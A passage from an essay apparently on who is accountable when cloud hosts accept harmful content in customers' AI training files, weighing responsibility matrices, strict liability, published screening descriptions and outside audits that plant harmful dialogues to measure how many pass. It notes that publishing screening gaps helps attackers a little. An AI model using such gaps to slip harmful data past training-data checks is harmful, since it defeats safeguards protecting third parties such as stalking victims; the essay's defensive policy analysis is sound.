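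| Remedy | Part of the test it helps with | Effect on accidents | Effect on attacks | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A separate row for harmful content | Stated duty | Good, if it tells customers what to look for | None, if the row is marked "customer" | Easy to ignore |
| A named accountable party | Named party | Some | Good, if it is the host | The host takes on legal risk |
| A published description of checks | Stated duty and some evidence | Good, since customers learn what the host won't catch | Small | Helps attackers a little |
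| Outside attestation | Evidence, and a lost certificate as a consequence | Some | Good, if the auditor tests realistic attacks | Cost |

The easiest option is a separate row. Nscale could add "Harmful content in training data" to its matrix in an afternoon, and its customers would no longer have to guess what "content" means. The phone company might then find the 40 dialogues. But if the row made only the customer responsible, it would mostly clarify the host's position in a dispute.

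Naming an accountable party does more for the people at risk. The Coalition for Secure AI's rule of one accountable party per activity would suit this, as long as that party is the host. The phone company could still be responsible for reading its file, while the host would answer for whether a check took place. The host could be answerable without being liable for every harmful file that gets through. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* notes that people often confuse responsibility with liability, and that writers such as Nissenbaum emphasise answerability instead. A host could owe the public an explanation of what it checked and why a file passed, and face penalties only if it hadn't done what it said.

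Some lawyers would go further and impose strict liability, under which a company pays for harm even if it wasn't careless. According to a review of Cobbe and colleagues' article, published in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, the problem of many hands has already led to arguments for this approach. Victims would not have to work out who had been careless. But strict liability is better suited to compensating victims than to getting hosts to screen, because a host with an excellent filter would pay as much for the same harm as a host with none, and both might respond by refusing difficult customers.

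A host could describe its screening publicly without revealing how the filter works. It could state which kinds of harm it looks for, whether it checks before or after training, what happens to rejected files and how to appeal. It could also publish how many files it checked and rejected each year, and promise notice before dropping a check. Microsoft has already published a good part of this for Azure, though not the yearly figures. An attacker would learn that phone tracking wasn't on the list, which is a real drawback, but the phone company would learn this too and know to look for it.

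Outside attestation would be the biggest change, since the other three all rely on the host's word. A basic version needs no new technology, although Reuel and colleagues list the verification of training data and verifiable audits among the field's open problems. An auditor could open ordinary accounts, upload files with planted harmful dialogues and count how many passed screening. The auditor could also include files like Ayala's to measure wrongful rejections.

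The audit would need a manageable number of test files. If the auditor planted 300 harmful files and the host caught them all, the host's miss rate for files of that kind would probably be below 1%, because a check that missed 1% would catch all 300 only about 5% of the time (0.99^300 ≈ 0.05). The auditor could publish the result without revealing the files or thresholds, and the test wouldn't use any real customer's data. Last year's certificate wouldn't cover new kinds of attack, which would need new tests.

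I would start by having a host accept accountability for a check it has described, ask customers plainly to read their own files, and let an auditor plant bad files to test the check. That would give the phone company's customers and a stalker's victim someone to hold to account. A host that did this alone would take on legal risk that its competitors avoid, so hosts are unlikely to volunteer. Large business customers could ask for it in their contracts, as they already do with security audits. But they have less reason to care about strangers than about their own data, so a duty to protect strangers would probably have to come from a law.
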